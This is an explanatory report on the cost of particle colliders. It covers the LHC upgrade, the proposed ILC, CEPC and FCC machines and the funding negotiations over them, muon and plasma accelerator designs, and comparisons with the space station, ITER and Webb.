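With only two cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the treaty from that of the lower price, and CERN's fixed income was itself a reason to choose the cheaper machine. In 1994 the Council would not simply add 500 million francs to its planned contributions, even with the SSC gone. The same governments probably would not have paid for a 40 TeV collider on a new site. Stable funding let CERN finish an expensive project slowly, but it also kept the cost ceiling close to what CERN could save from its ordinary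 budget.

### The Higgs boson and the high-luminosity upgrade

The LHC's first beams circulated in September 2008, but an electrical fault soon damaged part of the ring and delayed the first collisions until November 2009. The machine reached 7 TeV in March 2010 and 8 TeV in April 2012. On 4 July 2012 CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, 28 years after a European workshop had identified the TeV range as the next step for particle physics. The collider was still running at little more than half its design energy. Its main detectors had been built to find a Higgs as heavy as 800 GeV, so a mass of 125 GeV was fortunate for a machine with limited energy.

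CERN is now rebuilding parts of the LHC to produce more collisions. The last beams before this work circulated on 27 June 2026, according to CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026). Lamont, writing for CERN, says the LHC will restart in June 2030, about a year later than previously planned. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) reports that the upgraded machine should then run through 2041.

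CERN (2026) says that workers will replace 1.2 km of magnets and other components, less than 5% of the ring. The most important new magnets squeeze the beams into a smaller spot just before they collide, which raises the luminosity. Nearly all the bending magnets will stay, so the maximum energy will not rise. Each crossing of two bunches should produce up to 200 collisions, compared with about 60 before the shutdown. Physicists hope that by 2041 they will have about six times as much data as the LHC had delivered by 2026. The extra data should let them measure to within a few per cent how strongly the Higgs interacts with several other particles, and observe pairs of Higgs bosons.

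Vandoni's *HL-LHC Budget & Schedule management* puts the upgrade's budget at 1.09 billion Swiss francs (about $1.35 billion at 2026 exchange rates), including 135 million francs in equipment from partners. Zerlauth (2025) gives about $1.5 billion and says CERN had already committed more than 80% of it. The CERN Council ranks the upgrade as Europe's highest medium-term priority in particle physics (*CERN Council updates the European Strategy*, CERN Courier, 2026). If the LHC still holds the energy record in 2041, the record will have stayed between 13 and 14 TeV for 26 years, longer than the 22 years the Tevatron held the record.

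## The machines proposed to follow the Large Hadron Collider

The three leading colliders proposed to follow the LHC would all run at lower energies than the LHC. The International Linear Collider (ILC), China's Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC) and the first stage of CERN's Future Circular Collider (FCC) would collide electrons with positrons at a few hundred GeV, mainly to study the Higgs boson. Physicists have had designs for such a machine for more than a decade, but no government has committed the money to build one.

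### What a Higgs factory does

Making a Higgs boson together with a Z takes a collision energy of at least 216 GeV, just above LEP's record, and production peaks around 240 to 250 GeV. Physicists call a collider that runs at this energy a "Higgs factory".

The LHC already makes Higgs bosons in large numbers. But because physicists know the energy of an electron–positron collision precisely, they can identify a Higgs boson there without detecting it. They measure the energy $E_Z$ and momentum $p_Z$ of the Z, and calculate the mass of whatever recoiled against it:

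$$M^2 = (E_{\text{collision}} - E_Z)^2 - p_Z^2,$$

with all quantities in energy units. In a 240 GeV collision, a Z with an energy of 104.8 GeV and a momentum of 51.6 GeV must have recoiled against something with a mass of 125 GeV. Counting these events shows how strongly the Higgs interacts with the Z, even if some Higgs bosons decay into particles that leave no trace in the detector.

### The International Linear Collider

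The ILC would fire electrons and positrons at each other from two straight accelerators, which avoids the radiation losses of a ring. An international team finished the design in 2013, with a collision energy of 500 GeV and an official cost of $7.8 billion plus 13,000 person-years of labour. Shiltsev (2015), in *On the Future High Energy Colliders*, saw no serious doubt that it could reach that energy but expected difficulty producing enough positrons and keeping the beams narrow. His cost formula, which follows US accounting, gave about $13 billion.

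Because the Higgs turned out to be light, half the planned energy was enough to study it. In 2017 the designers proposed starting with a 250 GeV machine about 20 km long, which they expected to cost up to 40% less. By Shiltsev's formula the saving is closer to a quarter, because cost rises only as the square root of energy and length. That would lower the price to about $10 billion, roughly what he thought the world could afford for one collider.

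Japanese physicists offered to host the ILC in 2012 and chose a site in the Kitakami mountains in northern Japan a year later, but their government never made the same offer. In 2018 a panel at the science ministry put the cost of the smaller version at 735–803 billion yen, or about $7 billion, including detectors. The Science Council of Japan then declined to support the project because it doubted that the expected results justified the cost and saw no firm prospect of other countries sharing it. The ministry said in March 2019 that it was not ready to offer to host the machine, and in 2022 another panel advised that even a preparatory laboratory would be premature.

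Part of the problem for the International Linear Collider (ILC) was that foreign governments wanted Japan to commit before they discussed their own shares of the cost, while Japan wanted to know those shares before committing. CERN's members already had a treaty that divided the costs of their projects, but the ILC's supporters had to negotiate everything from the beginning.

The long-term advantage of a straight collider over an electron ring is that engineers can extend it to reach higher energies. CERN's linear design, the Compact Linear Collider, could in principle reach 3 TeV, more than the LHC's effective collision energy of about 1.4 to 2 TeV. However, Shiltsev estimated that the 3 TeV version would cost $27 billion and draw almost 600 megawatts, and concluded that it was probably unaffordable. Even a 0.5 TeV version had an estimated cost of 7.4–8.3 billion Swiss francs, plus at least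 14,100 person-years of labour.

### China's Circular Electron Positron Collider

The CEPC would be a 100 km ring much like the one CERN is planning. In a technical design published in 2023, its designers estimated the cost at 36.4 billion yuan, or about $5 billion. CERN's estimate for a similar machine is $19 billion. The two figures do not cover exactly the same things, but lower construction costs in China probably account for much of the difference. As with the FCC, the tunnel could later hold a proton collider.

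European planners took the competition seriously. In July 2024, Table.Media's *Particle physics* reported growing signs that China would build its collider before CERN did. A CERN brochure quotes Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which warns of a Chinese lead "potentially jeopardising CERN's future".

China's government has not put the Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC) in its 2026–30 plan. Yifang Wang, who leads the project, told Physics Today in 2026 that Chinese physicists would instead seek their government's support for joining the Future Circular Collider (FCC). If CERN has not approved the FCC by 2029, they will try again to get the CEPC approved.

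The CEPC's omission from the plan matters for the cost ceiling because the machine was comparatively cheap, at $5 billion, and a single government could have approved it. The government did not publish its reasons, so it is hard to tell whether it objected to the price or ranked other projects higher.

### The Future Circular Collider

CERN's plan has two stages in the same tunnel. The first, FCC-ee, is an electron–positron collider in a ring 91 km around and about 200 m below the French–Swiss border. The second, FCC-hh, would replace it with a proton collider decades later.

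FCC-ee would run at energies from 88 to 365 GeV, a range its designers chose to produce four kinds of particle in large numbers. The yields below, from CERN Courier, are for a 15-year programme.

| Approximate collision energy | Main product | Expected number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 GeV | Z bosons | 6 trillion |
| 160 GeV | Pairs of W bosons | 240 million |
| 240 GeV | Higgs bosons | 2.7 million |
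| 365 GeV | Pairs of top quarks | 2 million |

LEP's experiments recorded about 17 million Z bosons in the 1990s, so FCC-ee would produce about 350,000 times as many. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, which means that the same measurements could become almost 600 times more precise if nothing else limited them. (In practice, imperfect detectors and theoretical calculations would take up some of this gain.)

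CERN published a feasibility study in March 2025, and its Council reviewed it that November. According to Physics Today, the study found no technical barriers to building FCC-ee. FCC-ee's accelerating cavities and ordinary magnets rely on existing technology, unlike the high-field magnets that the proton collider needs.

CERN estimates that its proposed ring would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs, or about $19 billion. Excavation accounts for over 5 billion francs, slightly more than a third of the total. Shiltsev's formula gave about $11 billion, in 2014 dollars, for a similar ring. Inflation since then explains only about half of the difference, which would be larger if CERN's figure included the cost of its own staff, as the formula does.

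FCC-ee is difficult to make much cheaper because its tunnel is expensive and has to be full length from the start. A reduced version with two collision points instead of four, 40% less accelerating power and no top-quark programme would save only about 15%, or 2.3 billion francs, leaving a cost of about 13 billion. The cost of the tunnel is easier to justify if it will later house the proton collider than if it serves only a Higgs factory.

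On 22 May 2026, the CERN Council voted unanimously to update the European Strategy for Particle Physics, which guides the laboratory's priorities. The update took two years and drew more than 260 written submissions. The new strategy gives first priority to upgrading the LHC. Its preferred next flagship collider is FCC-ee, with the reduced version as the fallback. Karl Jakobs, the strategy secretary, told Physics Today that physicists would consider other designs, such as linear colliders or new machines in the LHC's tunnel, only if there was not enough money for even the reduced ring.

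The vote did not approve construction. According to CERN (2026), the Council asked managers for "a financially feasible funding plan" so that it could decide by 2028. In June, according to CERN Council's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), the Council approved the next stage of design work and arranged a retreat for February 2027 to discuss how members would govern the project. Some governments have asked for an analysis of other options for their own approval procedures. Costas Fountas, the Council's president, writes in *Regrouping for success* (2026) that CERN will provide a written analysis, but that the Council did not support developing alternatives in parallel.

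### The gap in the funding plan

CERN paid for most of the LHC by spreading the cost over many years of ordinary contributions, but the FCC is too expensive for that method alone. Construction would begin in the early 2030s and finish around 2045. Spread over 15 years, its cost of 15.3 billion francs is just over a billion a year, or more than 80% of the 1.23 billion that members contribute in 2026. CERN would also have to run the upgraded LHC until 2041. Jakobs says the project needs several billion additional francs.

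CERN's members raised their contributions by only 0.39% for 2026 under its indexing rules, according to CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council* (2025). Many members are spending more on defence because of the war in Ukraine, and Jakobs doubts that they can pay CERN more than they do now.

Private donors made the first large pledge toward the FCC, $1 billion (€860 million), which would cover about 5% of the cost. In December 2025, LMU Munich's *CERN gets 1 billion US dollar pledge for FCC* (2025) named the donors as the entrepreneurs Xavier Niel and John Elkann, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, and the Breakthrough Prize Foundation. The pledge is the first private funding for a major CERN project.

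The European Union could provide more. In July 2025 the European Commission included €3 billion for the FCC in its draft of the EU's next long-term budget. With the private pledges, that would make about 3.6 billion francs, just under a quarter of the total cost. If CERN needs around 5 billion francs from outside sources, these two would cover more than 70% of it.

The €3 billion is not yet secure, because every EU government must agree to the budget. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wants to cut several hundred billion euros from the proposal, deutschland.de reported on 22 November in *Merz* (2026). Five days later, a summit on the budget ended without a deal, according to Euronews' *EU budget summit collapses as row over money exposes strategy clash* (2026). The FCC is a tiny part of a draft worth nearly €2 trillion, so it may survive large cuts elsewhere.

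### Where the main governments stand

Germany, which pays about a fifth of CERN's budget, has been the most openly sceptical of the FCC. In February 2024 its research ministry told the CERN Council that the FCC "has to be considered as not affordable" and that CERN should prepare for a future without it. Lilienthal (2024), the official responsible for European research organisations, explained the ministry's position to German physicists that May in *Current view to FC @ CERN*. Germany's share of the investment would be €4–5 billion, on top of its annual CERN contribution, then €267 million. Lilienthal expected CERN's funding to stay constant "at best".

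The ministry seems to have allowed for a large overrun. CERN's estimate was then about 15 billion francs, and Germany's 21% share of that is little more than €3 billion. A German share of €4–5 billion implies a total of roughly €19–24 billion. Lilienthal listed uncertainties and risks among the reasons for concern, and noted that the figures did not include the experiments. A slide headed "Outlook" credited *Tunnel Visions*, the history of the SSC by Riordan and colleagues.

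Womersley (2024) argued in *Cern can't brush off German objections to flagship project* that such blunt public criticism from CERN's largest contributor should make the laboratory rethink its plans. Three other members said they were undecided, according to *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation* (Research Professional News).

Germany has since voted for the 2026 strategy, but the vote did not commit it to pay. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (October 2026) still described the country as reserved about financing the machine. CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, was trying to persuade governments that their companies would benefit from the technology, particularly high-temperature superconductors. The same article says operation could begin in the late 2040s, somewhat later than the 2045 date in Physics Today.

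Britain also joined the unanimous vote, and the Netherlands fully endorsed the resolution, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). However, Britain's research funding agency has withdrawn money from an upgrade to LHCb, one of the LHC's four main experiments, according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI's Cern funding withdrawal* (2026). The British government therefore seems unlikely to volunteer a large extra sum for a new collider.

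The United States signed a joint statement with CERN in April 2024 saying it intended to collaborate on FCC-ee if CERN's members chose to build it. The statement specified no sum and made any contribution subject to domestic approval. The United States gave $530 million toward the LHC, so even a contribution several times larger would leave most of the cost of FCC-ee to Europe.

### The proton collider and the next rise in energy

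FCC-ee would not exceed the LHC's record collision energy. The next increase would come from FCC-hh, which CERN now plans to run at about 85 TeV. Reaching the 100 TeV that physicists usually quote would require magnets of about 16.5 tesla in the same ring, instead of the planned 14.

CERN's 2019 design study put the cost of the 100 TeV version of the proton collider, in 2018 prices, at 17 billion francs if CERN had already built the tunnel for FCC-ee, and at 24 billion if it built the proton machine alone. Shiltsev's formula gives about $22 billion in 2014 dollars for an 85 TeV collider, excluding the tunnel. Both estimates depend on the future price of magnets that no factory yet makes in quantity.

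The proton collider would reach full energy around 2070. The record collision energy would then have risen about 6.5-fold since 2015, when the LHC reached 13 TeV. At the historical rate of tenfold every twelve years, it would have risen nearly 40,000-fold over the same period.

Building the electron machine first delays the energy record, but FCC-ee can use existing technology while engineers spend decades improving the magnets for the later proton collider and lowering their price. Building in two stages also splits the cost. However, governments in the 2050s, having already paid for the tunnel and the first collider, may refuse to pay for the second.

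### Is a discovery still guaranteed?

When physicists proposed the SSC and the LHC, they had an unusually strong argument that a collider exploring energies of about 1 TeV would find something new. Without a Higgs boson, the theory predicted that W bosons would scatter off each other increasingly often as their energy rose. At around 1 TeV the calculated probability exceeded 100%, which is impossible, so either a Higgs boson or some other unknown effect had to appear by that energy.

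The discovery of the Higgs removed this guarantee. With a Higgs of 125 GeV, the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, gives sensible probabilities at energies far beyond the reach of any planned collider. The theory is incomplete, because it does not explain dark matter or why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. But neither problem implies a particular energy at which new particles must appear. The particles responsible could be within reach of an 85 TeV collider, far too heavy for it, or light but so weakly interacting that more energy would not help.

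According to the news-summary site Improve the News, sceptics argue that the FCC lacks the clear target that justified the LHC, would take money from other research for decades, and would reach its highest energies only around 2070. They think the evidence for it does not justify such a large gamble.

Supporters reply that precise measurements can reveal particles that are too heavy for the collider to make. In quantum theory, heavy particles slightly change how lighter ones behave. As a rule of thumb, a new particle of mass $M$ that interacts strongly with the Higgs changes the Higgs's other interactions by a fraction

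$$\delta \approx \left(\frac{246\ \text{GeV}}{M}\right)^2,$$

where 246 GeV is the strength of the Higgs field in empty space. A particle of 1 TeV would change them by about 6%, and one of 5 TeV by about 0.24%. Measurements with a precision of 2%, which is about what the upgraded LHC should achieve for its best cases, are therefore sensitive to masses of up to around 1.7 TeV.

A rough calculation shows how much further FCC-ee could go. About 7% of Z bosons decay into a pair of electrons or muons, which detectors measure especially well, so 2.7 million Higgs bosons would give about 180,000 clean recoil events. The random error in that count is 0.24%. The rate depends on the square of the interaction's strength, so the error in the strength is half as large, 0.12%. By the rule of thumb, that corresponds to a particle of about 7 TeV. However, background events would reduce the reach somewhat,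 and weakly interacting particles would leave a much smaller effect.

This method has worked before. By 1994, physicists had used LEP's measurements of the Z boson to estimate the top quark's mass at roughly 150 to 200 GeV, although the collider had far too little energy to produce a pair of top quarks. Fermilab announced the discovery of the top quark in 1995, and its mass turned out to be 173 GeV. But physicists already had strong reasons to believe that the top quark existed, whereas FCC-ee would look for the effects of particles that nobody has firmly predicted.

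By the formula above, measurements ten times more precise can detect the effects of particles only about three times heavier. A deviation from the theory's predictions would show that something was missing but not what it was, because a light particle that interacts weakly can have the same effect as a heavy one that interacts strongly. It would still give physicists a much better reason to build the proton collider and some idea of the energy it needed.

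FCC-ee would almost certainly measure the properties of the Higgs much better than the LHC can, and those measurements would be useful even if they all agreed with the Standard Model. In *Europe's Future Circular Collider could revolutionize particle physics*, Canelli (2026) considers the scientific case strong and describes funding as the remaining difficulty. Canelli is a vice-president of the CERN Council, which has endorsed the project. The disagreement is over whether better measurements, with only a chance of a discovery, are worth $19 billion.

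### Scientific certainty and price

The three proposals have reached different points, as the table shows. Their published costs follow different rules, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| | ILC | CEPC | FCC-ee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | Straight, about 20 km | Ring, 100 km | Ring, 91 km |
| Energy for Higgs studies | 250 GeV | 240 GeV | 240 GeV |
| Published cost | About $7 billion (2018) | About $5 billion (2023) | About $19 billion (2026) |
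| Expected host | Japan | China | CERN |
| Position in late 2026 | No commitment from Japan | Not in the 2026–30 plan | Decision due by 2028 |

European physicists agreed on FCC-ee after a long public debate, and their Chinese colleagues want to join it. Governments' objections are mostly about money. In a presentation, Lilienthal attributed the lack of funds to Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing, its climate obligations and its defence commitments. The one scientific reason given for waiting was to see the results of the upgraded LHC.

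The history of earlier colliders also suggests that price matters more than a guaranteed discovery. Congress cancelled the SSC even though it was almost guaranteed to make one. The LHC had the same guarantee and no remaining competitor, but in 1994 CERN's members would not add 500 million francs to their planned contributions. The FCC needs several times that much extra money, even after adjusting for inflation. A guaranteed discovery would help CERN's case, but governments might well still refuse to pay.

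This explanation is also consistent with the failure of the ILC and the CEPC to win approval, although both would do much of the same Higgs research as the FCC at a lower price. Fewer countries would have shared their cost. China would have paid most of $5 billion and Japan perhaps half of $7 billion or more, while Germany expected to pay €4–5 billion towards the FCC. In all three cases, a single government hesitated over a bill of a few billion dollars. Three cases cannot establish a general limit, and the two causes are closely linked, as the Science Council of Japan showed when it judged that the expected science did not justify the cost.

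The next collider would not raise the energy record, largely because physicists lack good evidence for a new particle at a particular higher energy. If they had such evidence for a particle of, say, 10 TeV, many would want to build the proton collider first, and CERN would have a reason to develop the magnets it needs faster. Without that target, a Higgs factory is the safer choice because physicists know what it will measure and at what energy. The proton collider would still have to wait for its magnets. CERN estimated in 2019 that building it first would cost 24 billion francs, and governments have yet to agree on 15.3 billion for the electron machine.

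## Muon and plasma accelerators as cheaper routes to high energy

Livingston and two colleagues proposed strong focusing in 1952, and a record-setting accelerator was using it by 1960. The main candidates to replace today's proton rings have taken much longer. In *Muon Collider* (2026), Palmer, Schulte and Shiltsev trace the idea of colliding muons, heavier relatives of the electron, to 1968. Toshiki Tajima and John Dawson proposed accelerating particles with waves in a plasma (an ionised gas) in 1979. Neither idea has led to a working collider, because each depends on several new devices that nobody has operated together. Current cost estimates also suggest smaller savings than earlier inventions brought.

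### Why collide muons?

A muon is about 207 times heavier than an electron. Radiation losses fall as the fourth power of the mass, so a muon loses about two billion times less energy per lap than an electron at the same energy in the same ring. Muons can therefore reach many TeV in a ring, while electrons are limited to about 0.5 TeV.

Muons also have no known parts, so all their energy goes into the collision. Palmer and colleagues calculate that a muon collider of 10–14 TeV would make pairs of heavy particles about as often as a 100 TeV proton collider. For particles that are not affected by the strong nuclear force, it would match a proton collider of about 200 TeV. The ring for a 10 TeV muon collider would be only 11.4 km around.

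The difficulty is that muons decay, on average 2.2 microseconds after they form if they are at rest. Relativity stretches this lifetime in proportion to a muon's energy. At 5 TeV, with a muon mass of 0.1057 GeV, it becomes

$$\tau = \frac{5{,}000\ \text{GeV}}{0.1057\ \text{GeV}} \times 2.2\ \mu\text{s} \approx 0.10\ \text{s}.$$

In a tenth of a second, a muon travels about 31,000 km, or 2,700 laps of the ring. Higher-energy muons live longer but need a proportionally larger ring, so the number of laps depends only on the strength of the magnets.

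Limited beam power makes luminosity fall as energy rises in most colliders, but muon colliders are an exception. In the designs Palmer and colleagues describe, going from 3 to 10 TeV raises the luminosity almost tenfold with 2.7 times the beam power. That nearly satisfies the rule that luminosity should rise as the square of the energy.

### From protons to colliding muons

A 10 TeV muon collider would work in five steps:

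1. Five times a second, an accelerator fires a short pulse of 5 GeV protons at a graphite target.
2. The impact produces pions, short-lived particles that decay into muons. A 20-tesla magnet around the target collects them.
3. A cooling channel on the scale of a kilometre turns the diffuse cloud of muons into a narrow beam.
4. Linear accelerators and a series of rings bring the muons to 5 TeV. The last ring takes about 10 milliseconds.
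5. The muons enter a separate ring and collide at two points until they decay.

Cooling is the least proven step. The muons pass through an absorber, such as liquid hydrogen, and lose momentum in every direction. Accelerating cavities restore only their forward momentum, so their sideways motion shrinks with each repetition. The absorbers also scatter the muons, which widens the beam. Designers limit this with strong magnets of up to about 40 tesla. They also plan to even out the muons' energies by bending the beam through wedge-shaped absorbers, so that the more energetic muons cross more material. Physicists call the full process six-dimensional cooling because it compresses the beam in three dimensions of position and three of momentum.

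The Muon Ionization Cooling Experiment in Britain showed that a single absorber can reduce the spread of a muon beam, but it did not include the cavities that restore forward momentum. The Muon g-2 experiment confirmed that wedge-shaped absorbers even out the muons' energies. According to the *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), prepared for the European strategy, nobody has tested full six-dimensional cooling. Cavities have reached the required fields inside a strong magnet, but the facility that tested them no longer exists.

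Acceleration is a different problem because the magnets must change strength within milliseconds. The largest accelerating ring would be about 35 km around, three times the size of the collider ring, and the accelerating rings together would use about 65% of the site's electricity. Their magnets would store around 200 megajoules. Losing that energy five times a second would use a gigawatt, so the power supplies must recover almost all of it after each pulse.

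Muons that decay in the collider ring produce electrons that would deposit about 500 watts of heat per metre. Removing that heat from magnets near absolute zero would take about 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, but a tungsten lining 3 cm thick should stop about 99% of the heat from reaching them. The decays also produce narrow beams of neutrinos, which leave the ground many kilometres away and create a little radiation there. Designers plan to spread these beams by slowly moving the magnets, and to fence off two areas in the Jura mountains. The radiation dose rises as the cube of the energy, and Shiltsev puts the practical limit for muon colliders at about 30 TeV.

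### The price of a muon collider

Shiltsev's 2014 cost formula gave an estimate of $12.9 billion, plus or minus $4 billion, for a 6 TeV muon collider. Its estimated cost per TeV was just over a quarter of that for a 3 TeV linear electron–positron collider. Roser and colleagues later estimated that a 10 TeV muon collider would cost $12–18 billion, compared with $30–50 billion for a 100 TeV proton ring.

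The International Muon Collider Collaboration has since made a more detailed estimate, based on designs for the main components. *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) gives its figures, which exclude the detectors:

| Muon collider | Cost range (billion francs) | Most likely cost (billion francs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 TeV at CERN | 9–18 | 12 |
| 7.6 TeV at CERN | 12–25 | 17 |
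| 10 TeV on a new site | 14–28 | 19 |

At 2026 exchange rates, 19 billion francs is about $24 billion. Palmer and colleagues describe the new figures as very consistent with the earlier range of $12–18 billion. That description seems generous, although inflation and a stronger franc explain part of the gap. The *Physics Briefing Book* cautions that a realistic cost estimate will be available only after the research programme succeeds.

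A 10 TeV muon collider would still be good value compared with CERN's plans. Arduini and colleagues put the FCC's proton stage at 19.1 billion francs, plus 15.3 billion for the electron–positron machine and the tunnel. The muon collider would have a similar reach to the proton stage for a little over half the combined price, although it would not replace the electron–positron programme. It would also draw less power than the proton ring's 355 MW. Palmer and colleagues estimate about 200 MW, while *The muon collider* (2026), a study of reusing the tunnel of a cancelled Russian collider, gives about 300 MW.

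The 10 TeV muon collider's total cost would probably exceed that of FCC-ee, which governments have not yet agreed to fund. The 3.2 TeV version would be cheaper and have roughly twice the LHC's effective energy, but its estimated cost depends on fitting the accelerating rings into CERN's existing tunnels. Arduini and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated that they fit.

By these estimates, using muons would cut the cost of a given energy reach by a half to two-thirds. Colliding beams brought a much larger saving at the Super Proton Synchrotron. Even a 10 TeV muon collider would leave collision energy far below the old trend.

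### Acceleration in plasma

The electric field in a metal cavity is limited because a strong enough field causes sparks that damage the metal. Superconducting cavities reach about 31.5 million volts per metre, and ordinary ones about 100 million. A plasma can support much stronger fields because its atoms have already broken up into electrons and ions.

A short laser pulse or bunch of particles passes through the plasma and pushes the electrons aside, while the much heavier ions barely move. The electrons then spring back and overshoot, which creates a wave behind the pulse, like the wake of a boat. A second bunch of electrons, following at the right distance, gains energy from the wave's electric field. The strongest field the wave can support is about

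$$G \approx 100\ \text{GV/m} \times \sqrt{\frac{n}{10^{18}\ \text{cm}^{-3}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of free electrons per cubic centimetre and a GV is a billion volts.

Laser-driven experiments have reached 10 GeV in 30 cm, according to *Report on the Advanced Linear Collider Study Group (ALEGRO) Workshop 2026* (Verra, Cros and Muggli, 2026). That is an average of 33 GV per metre, about a thousand times that of superconducting cavities. In *Revealing Laser and Electron Beam Evolution in 10-GeV-class Laser–Plasma Accelerators*, Tang, Picksley and colleagues (2026) measured the beam at several points along such an accelerator and used the results to check their simulations. The simulations suggest that the same laser energy could produce about 20 GeV in 70 cm.

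### From one plasma stage to a collider

At 33 GV per metre, an electron would need only 150 metres of plasma to reach 5 TeV. But each laser pulse soon runs out of energy, so the beam would have to pass through about 500 stages, each using a fresh pulse to add 10 GeV. The equipment between stages takes up most of the length. Designers of a 10 TeV plasma collider hope for an average of at least 0.5 GV per metre, which would make the accelerator for each beam up to 10 km long.

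The joins between stages also have to be almost perfect. If each lost 1% of the particles, fewer than 1% would survive all 500 stages. Erik Adli and Carl Lindstrøm of the University of Oslo have designed a compact system of plasma lenses to carry the beam from one stage to the next. In simulations of two stages, it preserved the beam's quality. Verra and colleagues still list an experimental test with two multi-GeV stages among the demonstrations the field needs.

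Beam quality has improved in single stages. Some experiments have kept the energy spread below 0.1%. One plasma accelerator powered a free-electron laser for tens of thousands of shots, and this kind of light source needs a very uniform beam. A collider would need this quality along with high energy, many stages and a high repetition rate.

Positrons are harder to accelerate in plasma than electrons. The ions left behind the driving pulse attract electrons and keep them in a narrow beam, but they push positrons outwards. A proposed Higgs factory called HALHF avoids the problem by accelerating only its electrons in plasma and using ordinary cavities for the positrons. For collisions at 10 TeV, physicists are also considering colliders that use lasers to convert two electron beams into beams of high-energy photons.

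A collider also needs bunches in rapid succession, and the plasma has to recover between them. At the FLASHForward facility in Hamburg, physicists accelerated electrons at a rate of about a million bunches per second, with a field of 0.84 GV per metre. HALHF's bunches would come about 60 times closer together, and the beams driving the plasma would carry about 50 times more power. Nobody yet knows whether the plasma could recover fast enough, or how hot it would become.

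Efficiency matters because a linear collider uses each bunch only once. In beam-driven experiments, 60% of the driving beam's energy went into the wave, and 42% of the wave's energy went into the accelerated bunch. Together, these efficiencies would transfer about 25% of the driving beam's energy to the bunch, before counting the electricity lost in making the driving beam. Shiltsev lists power demands of 620 MW to 1 GW for 15 TeV plasma colliders, three to five times CERN's average consumption.

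Cost estimates for plasma colliders are little more than guesses. Shiltsev's 2014 formula gave $9 billion, plus or minus $3 billion, for the tunnels, power supply and driving beams of a 10 TeV machine, but this left out the plasma stages because nobody knew their price. In the 17 accelerators behind the formula, the main accelerating parts cost about as much as everything else combined. If the same were true of a plasma collider, the total would be about $18 billion, but there is little reason to expect plasma stages to follow that pattern.

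Roser and colleagues estimated that a 15 TeV plasma collider would cost $18–50 billion if particle beams drive the plasma and $18–80 billion if lasers do. The top of each range is at least as high as the top of the range for a 100 TeV proton ring. Shiltsev wrote in 2023 that a plasma collider would be extremely expensive with the technology of the time, and that nobody had yet shown how to improve cost efficiency by the several orders of magnitude needed. An international group is working on a 10 TeV design that should be detailed enough for a rough cost estimate, according to *Design Initiative for a 10 TeV pCM Wakefield Collider* (2025).

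### Paying for the tests

The immediate obstacle to muon colliders is engineering. Palmer and colleagues, who have long worked on the idea, report no fundamental barrier. Arduini and colleagues are more cautious, rating several of the technologies at level 3 or lower on a nine-level readiness scale and noting that nobody has simulated the machine from start to finish.

The United States has given muon colliders the strongest official support. In 2023 its particle physics advisory panel, P5, recommended exploring whether the country could host a 10 TeV muon collider, which it called the "muon shot". A 2025 National Academies report made research towards such a machine its highest priority. Neither recommendation commits money to building one.

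The collaboration's full research programme would take ten years and require about 320 million francs in materials and 2,700 person-years of work. At CERN's average staff cost, the work would add about 570 million francs, bringing the total to less than 5% of the likely price of the 10 TeV collider. The programme includes work towards a cooling demonstrator, which would send a muon beam through a section of the cooling channel. *The Muon Collider* (2025) gives figures for the demonstrator at one CERN site that add up to about 138 million francs in materials and 230 person-years.

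These sums are well within what particle physics can afford, since CERN is spending more on the LHC upgrade. But the demonstrator has to compete for resources with that upgrade and with the FCC. Arduini and colleagues say a shortage is already slowing research, and they expect no decision on building the demonstrator until after a review in 2028. Europe's plan for 2027 to 2031 stretches out work that could be done in three or four years.

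More money would shorten the wait only up to a point. Palmer and colleagues allow about seven years for developing the technology, seven to ten for demonstrating it, five for preparation and nine for construction. Done in sequence, these stages would take 28 to 31 years.

Plasma colliders face a harder scientific problem, because physicists do not yet know whether plasma can accelerate positrons well enough. Money for collider research is also scarce. In the United States, the 10 TeV design study relied on laboratories' internal research funds, which were due to end in September 2026. Verra and colleagues think a two-stage demonstrator would be so large and expensive that only a major long-term project could support it.

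Plasma accelerators have other users, which may help pay for their development. Laboratories plan to use them in light sources, including EuPRAXIA in Italy and PETRA IV in Hamburg. These projects should make single stages more reliable, but they need only electrons, at energies below 20 GeV, so they will do little to solve the problems of accelerating positrons or joining hundreds of stages.

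## Cost limits on other big science machines

No collider has cost much more than $10 billion, but governments have spent that much or more on other scientific machines, including the International Space Station, the James Webb Space Telescope, and ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. All three cost several times their first estimates, and each came close to being stopped.

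| | Space station | ITER | Webb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First estimate | $8 billion (1984) | About $5 billion | $1 billion (2001) |
| Later cost | Over $100 billion by 2014, including operation | Over $22 billion, plus about €5 billion announced in 2024 | About $10 billion |
| Timetable | Proposed 1984, assembled in orbit 1998–2011 | Conceived 1985, treaty 2007, research from 2034 | Top priority 2001, launched 2021 |
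| Who paid | US about three-quarters, with Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada | EU about 45%, six other members about 9% each | Mostly the US, with Europe and Canada |
| Closest to being stopped | One-vote margin in the House, 1993 | Dispute over the site | House committee's 2012 budget |

The station's total covers more than construction, so it is not comparable with a collider's construction cost. According to Spaceflight Now, the United States had spent almost $75 billion by 2014, including operations and 37 space shuttle flights. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the International Space Station* (2021) puts the running cost at about $3 billion a year, so American spending alone has probably passed $100 billion since 2014.

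### Two votes on consecutive days

By 1992 NASA had spent about $10 billion on the station without putting any of it into orbit, and expected the total to exceed $30 billion. President Clinton proposed a smaller version for about $25 billion. On 23 June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to build it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). The next day the House voted 280 to 150 against the SSC.

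These two votes are the best evidence against a fixed ceiling. The same politicians, worried about the same deficit, kept the station even though it cost more than twice as much as the SSC. The station also cost more each year, with $1.73 billion in the 1992 spending bill compared with the $640 million Clinton wanted for the SSC in 1994.

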